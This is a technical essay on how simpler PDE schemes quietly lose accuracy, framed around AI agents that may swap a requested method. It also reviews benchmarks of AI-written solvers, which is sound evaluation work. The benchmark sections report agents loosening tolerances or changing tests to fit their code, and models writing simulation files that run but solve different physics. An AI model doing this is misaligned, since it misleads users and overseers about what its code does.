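*Study Guide* (Langtangen, 2013) gives two practical reasons for choosing finite elements, which are that they easily handle complicated shapes and higher-order approximations. Replacing them with the simplest finite-difference code loses both advantages.

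Suppose a metal disc of radius 1 receives heat through its rim at a fixed rate per unit length. On a rectangular grid, the easiest approach is to mark each cell as inside or outside the disc, which turns the rim into a staircase. The horizontal faces of the staircase cover the disc's width twice and the vertical faces cover its height twice, so their total length is 8, however small the cells are. The true circumference is 6.28, so if the code applies the heat flux to every exposed face, the disc receives 27% too much heat. A finite-element mesh with 32 straight edges around the rim has a perimeter only 0.16% too short, and doubling the number of edges divides that error by four.

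A staircase boundary does less harm if the user fixes the temperature at the rim instead. The boundary is then misplaced by up to about one cell, so the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing dx, and a formula that should be second-order gives first-order results.

Finite elements also have a natural place for flux conditions. For steady heat flow in a rod with conductivity k, temperature T and heat source f, the equation is −(kT′)′ = f. Multiplying by a function v and integrating by parts along the rod gives the weak form:

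∫ kT′v′ dx = ∫ fv dx + [kT′v] between the two ends

A finite-element program requires this equation to hold for each of its simple functions v. The last term contains the heat flux at the ends, so the program inserts the user's flux value there. Leaving the term out makes the ends insulated.

A finite-difference program needs a separate formula at the end of a rod. For an insulated end, the obvious formula copies the neighbouring temperature. For −T″ = 1 on a rod of length 1, insulated at x = 0 and held at T = 0 at x = 1, the exact temperature at the insulated end is 0.5. With ten intervals, copying gives 0.45, and halving the interval width only halves the error. Linear finite elements give exactly 0.5, as does a better finite-difference formula, which adds an imaginary point beyond the end that mirrors the first interior point.

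Jumps in a material property can do more damage. Suppose the left half of a rod has conductivity 1, the right half has conductivity 10, and the ends are at 0 and 1 degrees. The same heat flows through both halves, which puts the junction at 10/11, or about 0.91 degrees. An agent might write the rate of change like this:

```
rate = k[i] * (T[i-1] - 2*T[i] + T[i+1]) / dx**2
```

In the steady state the rate is zero, so `k[i]` cancels and the temperature profile is a straight line. The junction settles at 0.5 degrees on every grid. The same line of code is correct for a uniform rod, so a test on one material passes. In the weak form, k stays inside the integral, and linear elements that meet at the junction give 0.91 degrees there. Finite differences can match this if the code computes the heat flux between each pair of neighbouring grid points, using the conductivity there, and then takes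 the difference of the fluxes.

The user also loses local refinement. If a unit square contains one small feature that needs a spacing of 0.001, a uniform grid with that spacing has about a million points. A mesh whose triangles grow in proportion to their distance from the feature needs only a few thousand.

Finite-element methods can also give wrong results. *Extensible Programmatic Specification of Finite Element Methods* (2026) warns that in some problems the most common choice of element converges to the wrong answer at any mesh resolution. A user who needs a particular element therefore has to ask for it.

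### Why the unit square hides the swap

On a square with a uniform mesh, the two methods can produce identical equations. Cut every grid square along the same diagonal, so that it becomes two right triangles, and let T be linear on each triangle. For −ΔT = f, the weak form needs the integral of the product of slopes for every pair of corner functions. With the right-angled corner listed first, each triangle contributes:

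| | Right-angled corner | Second corner | Third corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-angled corner | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Second corner | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Third corner | −½ | 0 | ½ |

The spacing cancels because the slopes are proportional to 1/dx and the area to dx². The zeros appear because the functions at the two ends of the diagonal have perpendicular gradients.

Each interior grid point is a corner of six triangles. It is the right-angled corner in two of them and a sharp corner in four, so its own coefficient is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. Each horizontal or vertical edge belongs to two triangles, which gives each of those four neighbours a coefficient of −1. The diagonal neighbours get zero. For constant f, the result is

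4Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ₋₁,ⱼ − Tᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ − Tᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ = dx² f

Dividing by dx² gives the standard five-point finite-difference formula for the Laplacian. *Homework 2 of Math 226A Fall 2009*, a problem sheet from the University of California, Irvine, asks students to prove this equivalence. If the user prescribes the temperature along the whole boundary, the two programs return the same numbers up to rounding. But when f varies, the right-hand sides differ slightly, because finite elements average f over the surrounding triangles.

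A common tutorial test is good at finding bugs, but it can't show that a program uses finite elements, because a five-point finite-difference program passes it too. *Choosing a test problem*, part of a tutorial for the finite-element library FEniCS, uses the solution 1 + x² + 2y² on the unit square, for which the source term f is −6 everywhere. Linear elements reproduce this solution exactly at the mesh points, so any error above rounding level indicates a bug. FEniCS Project's *Extensions* turns the comparison into an automated test. In a newer version with square cells, Dokken reports a largest error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at the mesh points.

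Measuring the order of convergence doesn't necessarily help detect a substituted solver. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a system in which agents configure heat simulations for a fixed finite-element solver. The researchers verified the solver on three problems on the unit square. They confirmed second-order convergence on two of them, and the exact solution of the third is a straight line.

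One of the two second-order problems has a constant source, and its solution is a parabola. The error on the finest mesh was 0.00000557, which for a source of 1 is exactly the root-mean-square gap between the parabola and straight segments joining its true values at 129 evenly spaced points. So the values at the mesh points were exact, and the measured error came from drawing straight lines between them. A finite-difference program would have shown the same error and the same order of convergence. The system also simulated an L-shaped region and a plate with a hole, but the convergence tests didn't include those shapes.

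The agents in that system couldn't have replaced the solver. An agent that writes its own solver can also choose its own test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports an agent that tested its solver only on an axis-aligned unit cube, and the solver then failed on a distorted mesh.

### A wave that arrives late

Spectral methods are usually chosen for accuracy rather than geometry. When the solution is smooth, their error falls faster than any fixed power of dx, which is called spectral accuracy. For example, if the slope of e^(sin x) is computed on 16 evenly spaced points over one period, second-order central differences are off by up to 0.09. A Fourier method, which represents the function with sines and cosines, is off by less than a millionth. With 32 points, central differences are still off by up to 0.026, while the Fourier error has fallen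 to rounding level.

The loss is easiest to see in a travelling wave. The transport equation q_t + u q_x = 0 carries a profile q to the right at speed u without changing its shape. For the wave sin(kx), whose wavelength is 2π/k, the true slope is k cos(kx). The central difference is

(sin(k(x + dx)) − sin(k(x − dx)))/(2dx) = (sin(k dx)/dx) cos(kx)

The centered-difference derivative of a sine wave with wavenumber k, on a grid with spacing dx, has the right shape but is too small by the factor sin(k dx)/(k dx). The computed wave therefore travels at that fraction of the true speed, even if the program advances time exactly. *Group velocity and dispersion* derives the corresponding relation between frequency and wavelength.

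With 16 points per wavelength, k dx is 2π/16, or about 0.393, and the factor is 0.9745, so the wave runs about 2.5% slow. After traveling about 20 wavelengths, it lags by half a wavelength, and its crests lie where the troughs should be. Its height and shape don't change, so a plot of the final state looks correct unless the exact solution is drawn beside it.

A Fourier method with exact time integration has no such lag. It stores the amplitude and phase of each wave, and at each step it shifts the phase by exactly the amount that moves the wave a distance u dt. The result is correct up to rounding with either 16 or three points per wavelength.

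To keep the lag below 1% of a wavelength over the same 20 wavelengths, second-order differences need about 115 points per wavelength. In three dimensions, that is roughly 370 times as many grid points as a grid with 16 points per wavelength. A fourth-order difference formula is a far better substitute. At 16 points per wavelength, the computed wave travels about 640 wavelengths before it falls half a wavelength behind.

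A short burst of waves has a larger speed error than a continuous wave. Trefethen (1982), in *Group Velocity in Finite Difference Schemes*, sent a wave packet across a grid with eight points per wavelength, using second-order differences in both space and time. The individual crests should travel at about 0.91 of the true speed on that grid, but the packet travelled at 0.74. It barely spread out, so the error was not visible in its shape. For second-order schemes, the packet's speed error is about three times that of the crests when the waves are well resolved. With 16 points per wavelength and exact time integration, a packet runs 7.6% slow.

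Trefethen also warns that waves can partly reflect where the grid spacing changes. An agent that imitates local refinement by placing a finer rectangular grid inside a coarse one may therefore produce reflections that the exact solution doesn't have.

### Upwind differences and numerical diffusion

Central differences have another drawback for anyone writing the shortest possible code. Combined with explicit Euler on the transport equation, they amplify waves at every step. The growth factor is √(1 + C² sin²(k dx)), where C = u dt/dx is the Courant number, the number of cells that the flow crosses in one step. Taking the difference only on the side the flow comes from cures this. For u greater than zero, the result is the first-order upwind scheme:

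qᵢⁿ⁺¹ = qᵢⁿ − C(qᵢⁿ − qᵢ₋₁ⁿ)

A user who cares about sharp fronts may have asked for a high-resolution scheme instead. Such a scheme uses a second-order formula where the solution is smooth and moves towards upwind differencing near jumps, where ordinary second-order formulas create false ripples. Using upwind differencing everywhere also avoids the ripples but smears the solution.

A Taylor expansion gives the amount of smearing. The two differences in the scheme are, to leading order,

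(qᵢⁿ − qᵢ₋₁ⁿ)/dx = q_x − ½dx q_xx

(qᵢⁿ⁺¹ − qᵢⁿ)/dt = q_t + ½dt q_tt

The transport equation implies q_tt = u² q_xx. Substituting all this into the scheme gives

q_t + u q_x = ½u dx q_xx − ½u² dt q_xx = ½u dx(1 − C) q_xx

The right-hand side is a diffusion term that the original equation does not have. This is numerical diffusion, with coefficient D = u dx(1 − C)/2. At C = 0.5, half the contents of every cell move one cell along at each step and half stay behind, so a pulse spreads as it travels.

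Suppose u = 1, dx = 0.01 and C = 0.5, so that D is 0.0025. The starting pulse is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. Diffusion adds 2Dt to the square of that width, which starts at 0.0025, and the peak falls as the pulse widens. The fraction of the peak that remains is

√(0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.005t)) = 1/√(1 + 2t)

The pulse keeps about 95% of its peak at t = 0.05, after ten steps, and 58% at t = 1, after 200 steps. Keeping 95% until t = 1 would take a grid about 18 times finer and, at the same Courant number, about 340 times as much computation.

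Most quick checks miss this. The total amount of q stays constant apart from rounding, no value becomes negative, and the pulse arrives on time. The wave-speed formula in *Numerical Dispersion* (2023) depends on the wavelength and the Courant number C, but at C = 0.5 it gives the correct speed for every wavelength.

Shortening the time step, the usual remedy, makes the result worse. Halving dt reduces C to 0.25 and raises D to 0.00375, so the pulse keeps only half its peak at t = 1. At C = 1, the numerical diffusion vanishes and the scheme shifts the profile by exactly one cell per step. A test with u = 1 and dt = dx would therefore give a perfect result, even though the scheme smears the profile at almost every other setting.

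A finer grid reduces numerical diffusion, but it would not have reduced the false methane loss in the graphene project, which came from the wrong equation. Until the numerical diffusion is small, a diffusion coefficient fitted to measured data will be too low, in this example by about 0.0025.

### The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition

The upwind scheme also limits the time step. In one step, a grid value depends only on its own old value and that of its upstream neighbour, so information can cross at most one cell. If the flow carries material further than that, the true new value depends on data the program does not use. Refining the grid at the same Courant number then cannot guarantee the right answer.

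The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, published in 1928, requires that, as the grid becomes finer, the region of starting data a scheme uses include the region on which the true solution depends. For the upwind scheme, this means that C = u dt/dx must be at most 1, so dt ≤ dx/u. At C = 2, the scheme multiplies a sawtooth error by −3 at every step.

The condition is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Explicit Euler with central differences satisfies it whenever C is at most 1, yet still amplifies errors. An implicit scheme can link every grid point to every other in one step, so the condition does not limit C in that case.

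The limit is proportional to dx, so it tightens more slowly than the heat equation's explicit limit, which is proportional to dx². Refining the grid at a fixed time step can still make the run unstable. In the pulse example, where dt is 0.005, halving dx to 0.005 raises C to 1 and makes the answer exact, but halving it again raises C to 2 and the run blows up.

### Solutions that every scheme gets right

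Whether a test can reveal a cruder formula depends on the solution it uses. This table compares three basic difference formulas with the true derivative:

| Test solution | Upwind first difference | Central first difference | Central second difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| x | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| x² | Off by dx | Exact | Exact |
| x³ | Off by about 3x dx | Off by dx² | Exact |
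| x⁴ | Off by about 6x² dx | Off by 4x dx² | Off by 2dx² |

Testing on a uniform state or a steady linear temperature profile can't distinguish any of these formulas from a much more accurate method. A quadratic produces an error in the upwind formula but not in the central ones. The five-point Laplacian adds a second difference in x to one in y, so it is exact on 1 + x² + 2y², as the FEniCS test requires.

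Test solutions built from sines and exponentials have error at every order, so they can distinguish a second-order method from a spectral one. They are less useful for distinguishing linear elements from the five-point formula on the unit square, where both are second-order. Telling those two apart requires a different domain shape, an uneven mesh, or a flux condition on a slanted or curved boundary.

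### Shocks that move at the wrong speed

For the travelling waves and pulses above, refining the grid and shortening the time step in proportion eventually brings the answer close to the true one. That can fail when the solution contains a shock, a jump that moves through the material, as in the air ahead of a supersonic aircraft. The simplest equation that produces shocks is Burgers' equation, which has two common forms:

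q_t + q q_x = 0

q_t + (q²/2)_x = 0

The inviscid Burgers equation can be written as q_t + q q_x = 0 or as q_t + (q²/2)_x = 0. For smooth q, the two forms are identical by the chain rule. Each value of q moves at speed q, so high values catch up with lower ones ahead of them and form a jump. At the jump, q_x doesn't exist and the chain rule no longer applies. The second form still has a clear meaning there, because q²/2 is the flux, the rate at which q crosses a given point.

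Suppose q is 2 behind the shock and 1 ahead of it. The flux is 2 behind and 0.5 ahead, so q accumulates at a rate of 1.5. Moving the shock forward by one unit of length adds one unit of q, so the shock must travel at a speed of 1.5.

A conservative scheme keeps this balance. It updates each cell with the fluxes across its edges, and whatever leaves one cell enters the next. This is how finite-volume methods work. An agent asked for such a method might instead discretise the first form:

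```
rate = -q[i] * (q[i] - q[i-1]) / dx
```

Dividing both sides by qᵢ shows what this code conserves. The rate of change of qᵢ divided by qᵢ is the rate of change of ln qᵢ, so

d(ln qᵢ)/dt = −(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)/dx

The code conserves ln q instead of q, with q as the flux. If the program advances time accurately, the same argument as before gives a shock speed of (2 − 1)/(ln 2 − ln 1), or about 1.443, which is 3.8% too slow. The grid spacing doesn't appear in the result, so refining the grid doesn't reduce the error. If q is 1 behind the shock and 0 ahead, the computed shock never moves, although its true speed is 0.5.

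With dx = 0.01, the slower shock lags by about 0.003 at t = 0.05, less than a third of a cell. By t = 1 it lags by nearly six cells.

In the classic analysis, *Why nonconservative schemes converge to wrong solutions*, Hou and LeFloch (1994) prove that nonconservative schemes converge to the solution of a different equation, one with an extra source term. The error can be small and hard to detect at first, but it generally grows with time. Hou and LeFloch also show that a high-order nonconservative scheme needs only a local correction to converge to the right solution, so an agent would not have to discard the whole scheme.

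The equivalence theorem of Lax and Richtmyer covers only linear problems, so it doesn't rule out this failure. For shocks, the useful guarantee is a theorem Lax and Wendroff published in 1960. *Difficulties II*, a set of University of Leeds lecture slides, summarises it: if a conservative scheme converges, it converges to a weak solution, which satisfies the conservation law even across jumps.

*Why many theories of shock waves are necessary* (2008) extends the 1994 result to fluid models that have no conservative form. To define a shock in these models, the modeller has to specify extra information about how the state changes across the jump. The study finds that even schemes formally consistent with that information can converge with an error.

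### When finite differences are good enough

For a rectangular region with smooth coefficients, second-order finite differences are often a sensible choice. They need no mesh generator, and on a uniform grid they can give the same answer as linear finite elements. Several of the losses above can also be fixed. Special formulas next to a curved boundary can restore second-order accuracy for fixed boundary values, mirror points handle flux conditions on straight edges, and flux differences handle jumps in conductivity. An agent that includes these fixes and tells the user it changed the method may deliver a good solver.

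Finite differences can also suit problems that spectral methods handle badly. A Fourier method creates ripples around a jump in the solution, and its sines and cosines don't fit an irregular region. For a shock in a rectangular channel, a conservative high-resolution difference scheme is usually better.

The substitution may still make the program harder to adapt later. In Dokken's finite-element program, the mesh and the degree of the elements are separate settings, so a user can replace the square with another shape or change the degree from 1 to 2 for higher order. Making either change in a five-point program means deriving and coding new difference formulas. If the user asked for finite elements because the next job is a curved turbine blade, the five-point program isn't an acceptable replacement, even if its results match perfectly on the unit square.

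## What benchmarks of AI-written solvers measure

A five-point finite-difference program that matches a finite-element solver on the unit square would pass any benchmark that grades only numerical output. This matters because people use benchmark scores to decide which model to trust with simulation code. A benchmark can detect the substitution only if its prompt names a method and its grading depends on that method, and most published benchmarks meet neither condition.

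### Accuracy tests that leave the method open

*PDEAgent-Bench*, published in May 2026, contains 645 PDE problems. Its prompts name a finite-element library but let the model choose the mesh, the discretisation and the time-stepping. To pass, a solver must run, take at most three times as long as a baseline solver, and have at most ten times the baseline's error on a fixed grid of output points. With one attempt per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1% of the problems for DOLFINx, the current version of FEniCS, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 47.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 46.0%. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose to 59.8% when it had three attempts and was shown its error messages.

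A cruder scheme fails these limits only if it raises the error or the runtime enough. If the baseline has an error of 0.1%, nearly all from the mesh, a submission may have an error of up to 1%. A time-stepper as crude as explicit Euler, whose error was 0.5% in the earlier decay example, could stay within that limit. On a diffusion problem with a fine mesh, an explicit loop would more likely exceed the time limit. A staircase boundary might fail on accuracy, since some of the benchmark's 14 types of region have curved edges. The evaluator also collects data on each solver's discretisation, but these data don't affect whether the solver passes.

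The ODE-1000 benchmark, which Gaonkar and colleagues published in September 2025, consists of 1,000 word problems written by GPT-4.1, such as a capacitor discharging through a resistor. The model under test has to derive the equation, choose one of SciPy's solvers and write the code. The code counts as accurate if it runs and its relative error against the exact solution is below 1%. Code from Qwen2-7B, a small open model, ran on 93% of the test problems, and 91.4% of those runs were accurate.

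That score doesn't penalise slow solvers, so SciPy's adaptive RK45 could score well even on stiff problems. GPT-4.1 was instructed to produce problems on which any other method would fail or be inaccurate. But the filtering that Gaonkar and colleagues describe ran only the code supplied with each problem, so it didn't test whether other methods failed.

A benchmark reveals more about the scheme if it also measures how the error shrinks on finer grids. According to Hamdi and colleagues, CodePDE, a framework from 2025, gives the model the equations, the starting and boundary conditions and a function interface, then measures error, convergence and runtime. A convergence test can distinguish a first-order scheme from a second-order one, but not explicit Euler from implicit Euler, since both are first-order. Detecting a substitution would also require comparing the measured order with a requested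 one, and CodePDE's prompts don't request one.

### Equations that look stiff and are not

Gaonkar and colleagues also built a test of solver choice alone. Its equations contain large coefficients that cancel after some algebra. An equation in the same style is

y′ = −(1 + 5000(sin(t + π/2) − cos t))y

Because sin(t + π/2) equals cos t, the inner bracket is zero and the equation is just y′ = −y. An explicit solver handles that easily, although the 5000 looks like a sign of a very fast process, which would call for an implicit solver. Other problems hide the cancellation in inverse functions, such as arcsin(sin t), or in products of polynomials. The model explains its reasoning and then answers "explicit solver" or "implicit solver", without writing any code.

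Gaonkar and colleagues tried two prompts. The plain prompt described which solvers suit stiff and non-stiff problems. The guided prompt added an instruction to simplify the coefficients first and a rule of thumb for how negative an eigenvalue (here, the coefficient of y) must be for a problem to count as stiff. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the plain prompt, then with the guided one.

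| Model, tested in 2025 | Trigonometric | Polynomial | Inverse functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.4 → 56.5 | 50.0 → 83.3 | 10.9 → 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7 → 100 | 92.6 → 100 | 76.4 → 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.1 → 97.8 | 100 → 100 | 96.4 → 100 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched on | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

GPT-4.1 could evidently do the trigonometry, but it usually didn't unless prompted to. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model than Qwen3 235B, didn't need that prompting once it could reason before answering. Current models would probably solve the whole set easily.

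The correct answer is always an explicit solver, so a model that gave that answer every time would score 100%. The test detects models that choose an implicit method because a number is large, without checking whether they need one. The chemist's agent made the opposite mistake, and a habit of writing explicit loops would only raise its score here. No prompt asks for a particular solver, so the test doesn't measure whether models use the one requested.

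### A model judges the solver

*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use PETSc as an expert would. PETSc is a large professional library of solvers for parallel computers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each attempted six problems three times, without seeing compiler errors or test results. The prompts give the equations and conditions but deliberately leave out whether a problem is stiff and which solver suits it.

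Of the 54 programs, 25 failed to compile or crashed and scored zero. The others received up to 100 points for accuracy, speed, code quality, correct use of PETSc and suitability of the method. Average scores, including the zeros, were 39.0 for Claude, 38.9 for Gemini and 32.6 for GPT-5.2.

One of the problems is Robertson's set of reactions. Six of the nine attempts compiled and ran, and the average score for those programs ranged from 48 to 76 points, depending on the model. Gemini's code was clean but inaccurate because it used loose tolerances for the integrator. Zhang and colleagues score accuracy as e^(−ε/0.001), where ε is the relative error, so an error of 0.1% earns 0.37 out of 1 and an error of 1% earns almost nothing. The request left the tolerance open, so Gemini's choice was poor but did not depart from what was requested.

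The benchmark relies mainly on a language model to judge whether the algorithm and solver are suitable. GPT-5.2 judged every program, including its own. Zhang and colleagues then gave 12 of the programs to Claude Opus 4.6 as a second judge, and the total scores changed by 1.1 points on average. This agreement between the two models doesn't show that their scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues name a comparison with human PETSc experts as an important next step.

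The solver's suitability counts for only 15 of the 100 points. If the Robertson run ended at t = 40, a compiled explicit Euler program could probably finish it in less than half a second, with an error far below 0.1%. Such a program could earn nearly full marks for accuracy and speed, and could score up to 85 even if the judge gave it zero for suitability.

The prompt for one problem, on Darcy flow (the slow movement of a fluid through porous material), does name a method. Zhang and colleagues required finite elements to make copying harder, because PETSc's own tutorial solves a similar problem with finite differences and the models have probably seen it in training. A model could make the kind of swap described in the previous section, but none of the benchmark's 14 evaluators specifically checks for finite elements, so a swap is caught only if the judge detects it. Claude's program ran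 in all three attempts, GPT-5.2's in one and Gemini's in none. The published results don't show whether the four programs that ran used finite elements.

Zhang and colleagues criticise other scientific benchmarks, including the fluid dynamics benchmark CFDLLMBench, for focusing on whether the code produces the expected result.

### Reading the equations from an input file

A verifier can also inspect the code instead of its answer. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for MOOSE, the finite-element platform from the graphene project. The paper's benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 simulation requests, each with an expert-written reference input.

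A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equation as separate objects. For a heated body with temperature T, conductivity k, density ρ, heat capacity c and heat source q, the list might be:

| Object in the file | Term |
| --- | --- |
| `HeatConductionTimeDerivative` | ρc ∂T/∂t |
| `HeatConduction` | −∇·(k∇T) |
| `HeatSource` | −q |

MOOSE adds the terms and sets the sum to zero, so this file encodes ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) − q = 0. The verifier looks up each object in a table, takes the coefficients from the file's list of materials and rebuilds the equation. It does the same for the initial and boundary conditions. Then it compares each item with the expert's version and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved, without running a simulation or using an AI model to judge the file.

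Song and colleagues tested the verifier on edited copies of the expert files. It accepted all 962 copies with edits that left the physics unchanged, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. Of the 1,313 copies with changed physics, it flagged 1,286 and accepted none. The remaining 27 were unresolved or no longer contained an equation it could rebuild.

The models did much worse than the verifier. Many of their files ran but described a different problem from the one requested:

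| Model | Date of the test | Files that ran, out of 220 | Share of those with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 145 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 112 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2026 | 91 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | 110 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | November 2026 | 143 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | November 2026 | 133 | 30% |

Results from the two dates are not directly comparable because in November each model wrote its own specification of the problem before writing the file. All the GPT models ran with reasoning switched off and produced each file in a single response, so an agent that reasons and revises might do better.

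Most violations changed the answer. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the May files and found an error above 1% in 56 of the 63 files with a violation, but in only 6 of the 48 that passed every check. A few violations are false alarms, because the verifier doesn't recognise every equivalent way of writing an equation.

The May prompt included an instruction to use every stated value exactly and never substitute a default. Coefficient violations were still the most common kind, occurring in 104 of the 180 files with violations. The November prompt included an instruction not to simplify the physics to make the file easier to run. Violations still occurred, but the verifier can't distinguish simplifications from misreadings, so the results don't establish that the models ignored this instruction.

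MooseBench covers the equation but not the scheme. Consider these lines from an input file:

```
[Variables]
  [T]
    order = SECOND
  []
[]
[Executioner]
  type = Transient
  scheme = bdf2
  end_time = 10
[]
```

The `order` and `scheme` lines in the MOOSE input request quadratic elements and a second-order BDF integrator. The verifier's published algorithm uses `type`, to check whether the problem is steady or changes with time, and `end_time`, but not `order` or `scheme`. If a model leaves out those two lines, MOOSE uses linear elements and first-order implicit Euler, and the verifier's description of the problem stays the same.

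Other numerical changes would probably pass too. The verifier's table lists the same formula for an ordinary time derivative and a "mass-lumped" one, a simplification that lets an explicit method avoid solving a linear system. It also lists the same formula for MOOSE's basic porous-flow transport term and a high-resolution version that keeps fronts sharp. This is correct for comparing equations, since each pair represents the same equation, but a user could receive a scheme that smears fronts along with a report that all checks passed.

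Judging from the algorithm and the table, Song and colleagues tried 23 types of edit, none of which changed the integrator or the element order. They state explicitly that the verifier doesn't assess the mesh or the discretisation error. Two files that passed every check differed from the expert's solution by about 100%, because the meshes in the files and in the expert's references were all too coarse to resolve a layer 0.3 millimetres thick.

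### Comparing the output with the requested scheme

Two benchmarks from Boston University come closest to checking a named method. One of them, *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), gives models 33 introductory tasks in structural mechanics. Each prompt contains a function's name, its inputs and a detailed description of what it must compute. The evaluator runs the function on fixed inputs and compares its output with that of a reference implementation. In the June 2026 version, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five.

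In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues published a harder set of 17 tasks and tested newer models. Several prompts name both the element and the integrator. One asks for the motion of an elastic solid under a constant load, using eight-node brick elements and Newmark integration, a family of time-stepping formulas common in structural engineering. The default settings select the explicit central-difference method. The function takes the mesh and the time step and must return the displacement of every mesh point at every step.

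That output can reveal the integrator. Take a single mass on a spring, u″ = 1 − u, which starts at rest, and a time step of 0.1. After one step, the displacement u is:

| Scheme | Displacement |
| --- | --- |
| Central difference, as requested | 0.005 |
| Explicit Euler | 0 |
| Symplectic Euler | 0.01 |
| Implicit Newmark with averaged acceleration | 0.0049875 |
| Exact solution | 0.0049958 |

All four schemes approach the exact solution as the step shrinks, but at a fixed step each gives a different number. The implicit version differs from the requested one by 0.25%, which would be too small to see on a plot and would pass a 1% accuracy test. The evaluator compares the output with that of the requested scheme, so a tolerance below 0.25% would reject the implicit version, and a tolerance below 0.08% would reject even the exact solution.

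In this set, each model answered every task five times without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall success rate, 87.1%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. But on a one-dimensional task that requires explicit Newmark integration, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in all five attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in three and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

A swapped integrator, a sign error and a wrongly numbered mesh point all count as the same failure, so these scores can't show how often a model replaced the requested method. A success is better evidence that the model used the requested method, since a different integrator would rarely reproduce every displacement within a tight tolerance. But the prompts are short and precise, and there is no library to install, so the tasks lack several conditions that might lead an agent to abandon a method in a real project.

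### Tests that must reject faulty code

Both FEM-Bench sets also have models write tests for each function. A test succeeds only if it accepts the reference implementation and rejects every faulty version assigned to it. Without the faulty versions, a test that accepts everything would succeed. For example, one task in the first set asks for a beam's stiffness matrix. One of its faulty versions swaps the beam's two bending stiffnesses, and another returns random numbers.

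GPT-5 wrote the best tests in the first set, with a success rate of 73.8%. In the November set, GPT-6 Astra reached 82.6% on tests, while Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing the functions, reached 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than Fable on functions (54.1%) but better on tests (74.3%). A model that writes good solvers is therefore not necessarily good at checking them. A high test score also doesn't guarantee that a model's tests would expose a swapped scheme, because the score depends on which faults the tests had to catch, and a cruder scheme that converges to the right answer is much harder to reject than a matrix of random numbers.

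Hamdi and colleagues also let six of the models work as agents that could run and revise their code. They then examined 249 submissions that failed the evaluation even though the agents had tested their work. Language models sorted the failures into categories that the researchers had developed partly by hand. The agent's tests left out relevant conditions in 73.1% of the cases and contained the same mistake as the code in 28.5%. In one case of the second kind, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and repeated the error when calculating the results its tests should expect.

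An agent that mistakes its explicit loop for an implicit solver could also write tests that miss the error, although none of the examples Hamdi and colleagues describe involves an integrator. In another 12.0% of the cases, the agent changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the code. GPT-5.6 Luna once set a tolerance larger than the displacement it was checking, so a structure that didn't move would have passed.

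In a small experiment, using separate agents to write and test the code helped. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, Hamdi and colleagues estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent, Claude Opus 5. The tester received the task description and a compiled program but not the source code, so it could detect a swapped scheme only through the program's behaviour.

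### What each benchmark checks

The last column of this table shows whether the grading would confirm that the code uses a method named in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Code runs | Accurate at one resolution | Convergence measured | Speed | Solver choice judged | Named method confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equations that look stiff (September 2025) | No code | No | No | No | Yes, against a known answer | No |
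| ODE-1000 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CodePDE (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PETSc benchmark (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by a model | Only if the judge notices |
| PDEAgent-Bench (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MooseBench (May and November 2026) | Yes | On a subset | No | No | No | No |
| FEM-Bench (June 2026) | Yes | Yes, against reference code | No | No | No | Indirectly, by matching output |
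| FEM-Bench successor (November 2026) | Yes | Yes, against reference code | No | No | No | Indirectly, by matching output |

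## Specifying the method in the request

A private request needs the same precision as the FEM-Bench prompts. If the chemist has a fifth-order method in mind but asks only for "an implicit solver", an agent that delivers implicit Euler has made no substitution to disclose.

### What a request has to fix

Engineering journals have long had rules against vague descriptions of methods, and the same rules work for requests. *Journal of Fluids Engineering*'s *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* requires authors to give the order of accuracy of individual terms, explain when iterative calculations stop and describe how the code treats boundaries. Calling a method a "conservative finite-volume formulation" and citing a general textbook isn't enough. The *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy* for the journals of the American Institute of Aeronautics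 and Astronautics (AIAA) also requires the values of any adjustable parameters and the way the code controls the error of each time step.

Applied to a request, these rules give the following list:

| Item | Wording that permits a swap | Wording that fixes the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-stepping formula | "an implicit solver" | The formula written out, or a named method with a citation |
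| Order | "high-order" | Second order in space for diffusion and for transport, fourth order in time |
| Implicit equations | "solve implicitly" | Newton's method, with all terms at the new time and a stated stopping tolerance |
| Step control | "adaptive steps" | Reject any step whose estimated error exceeds the stated relative and absolute tolerances |
| Element or basis | "finite elements" | Continuous quadratic elements on triangles |
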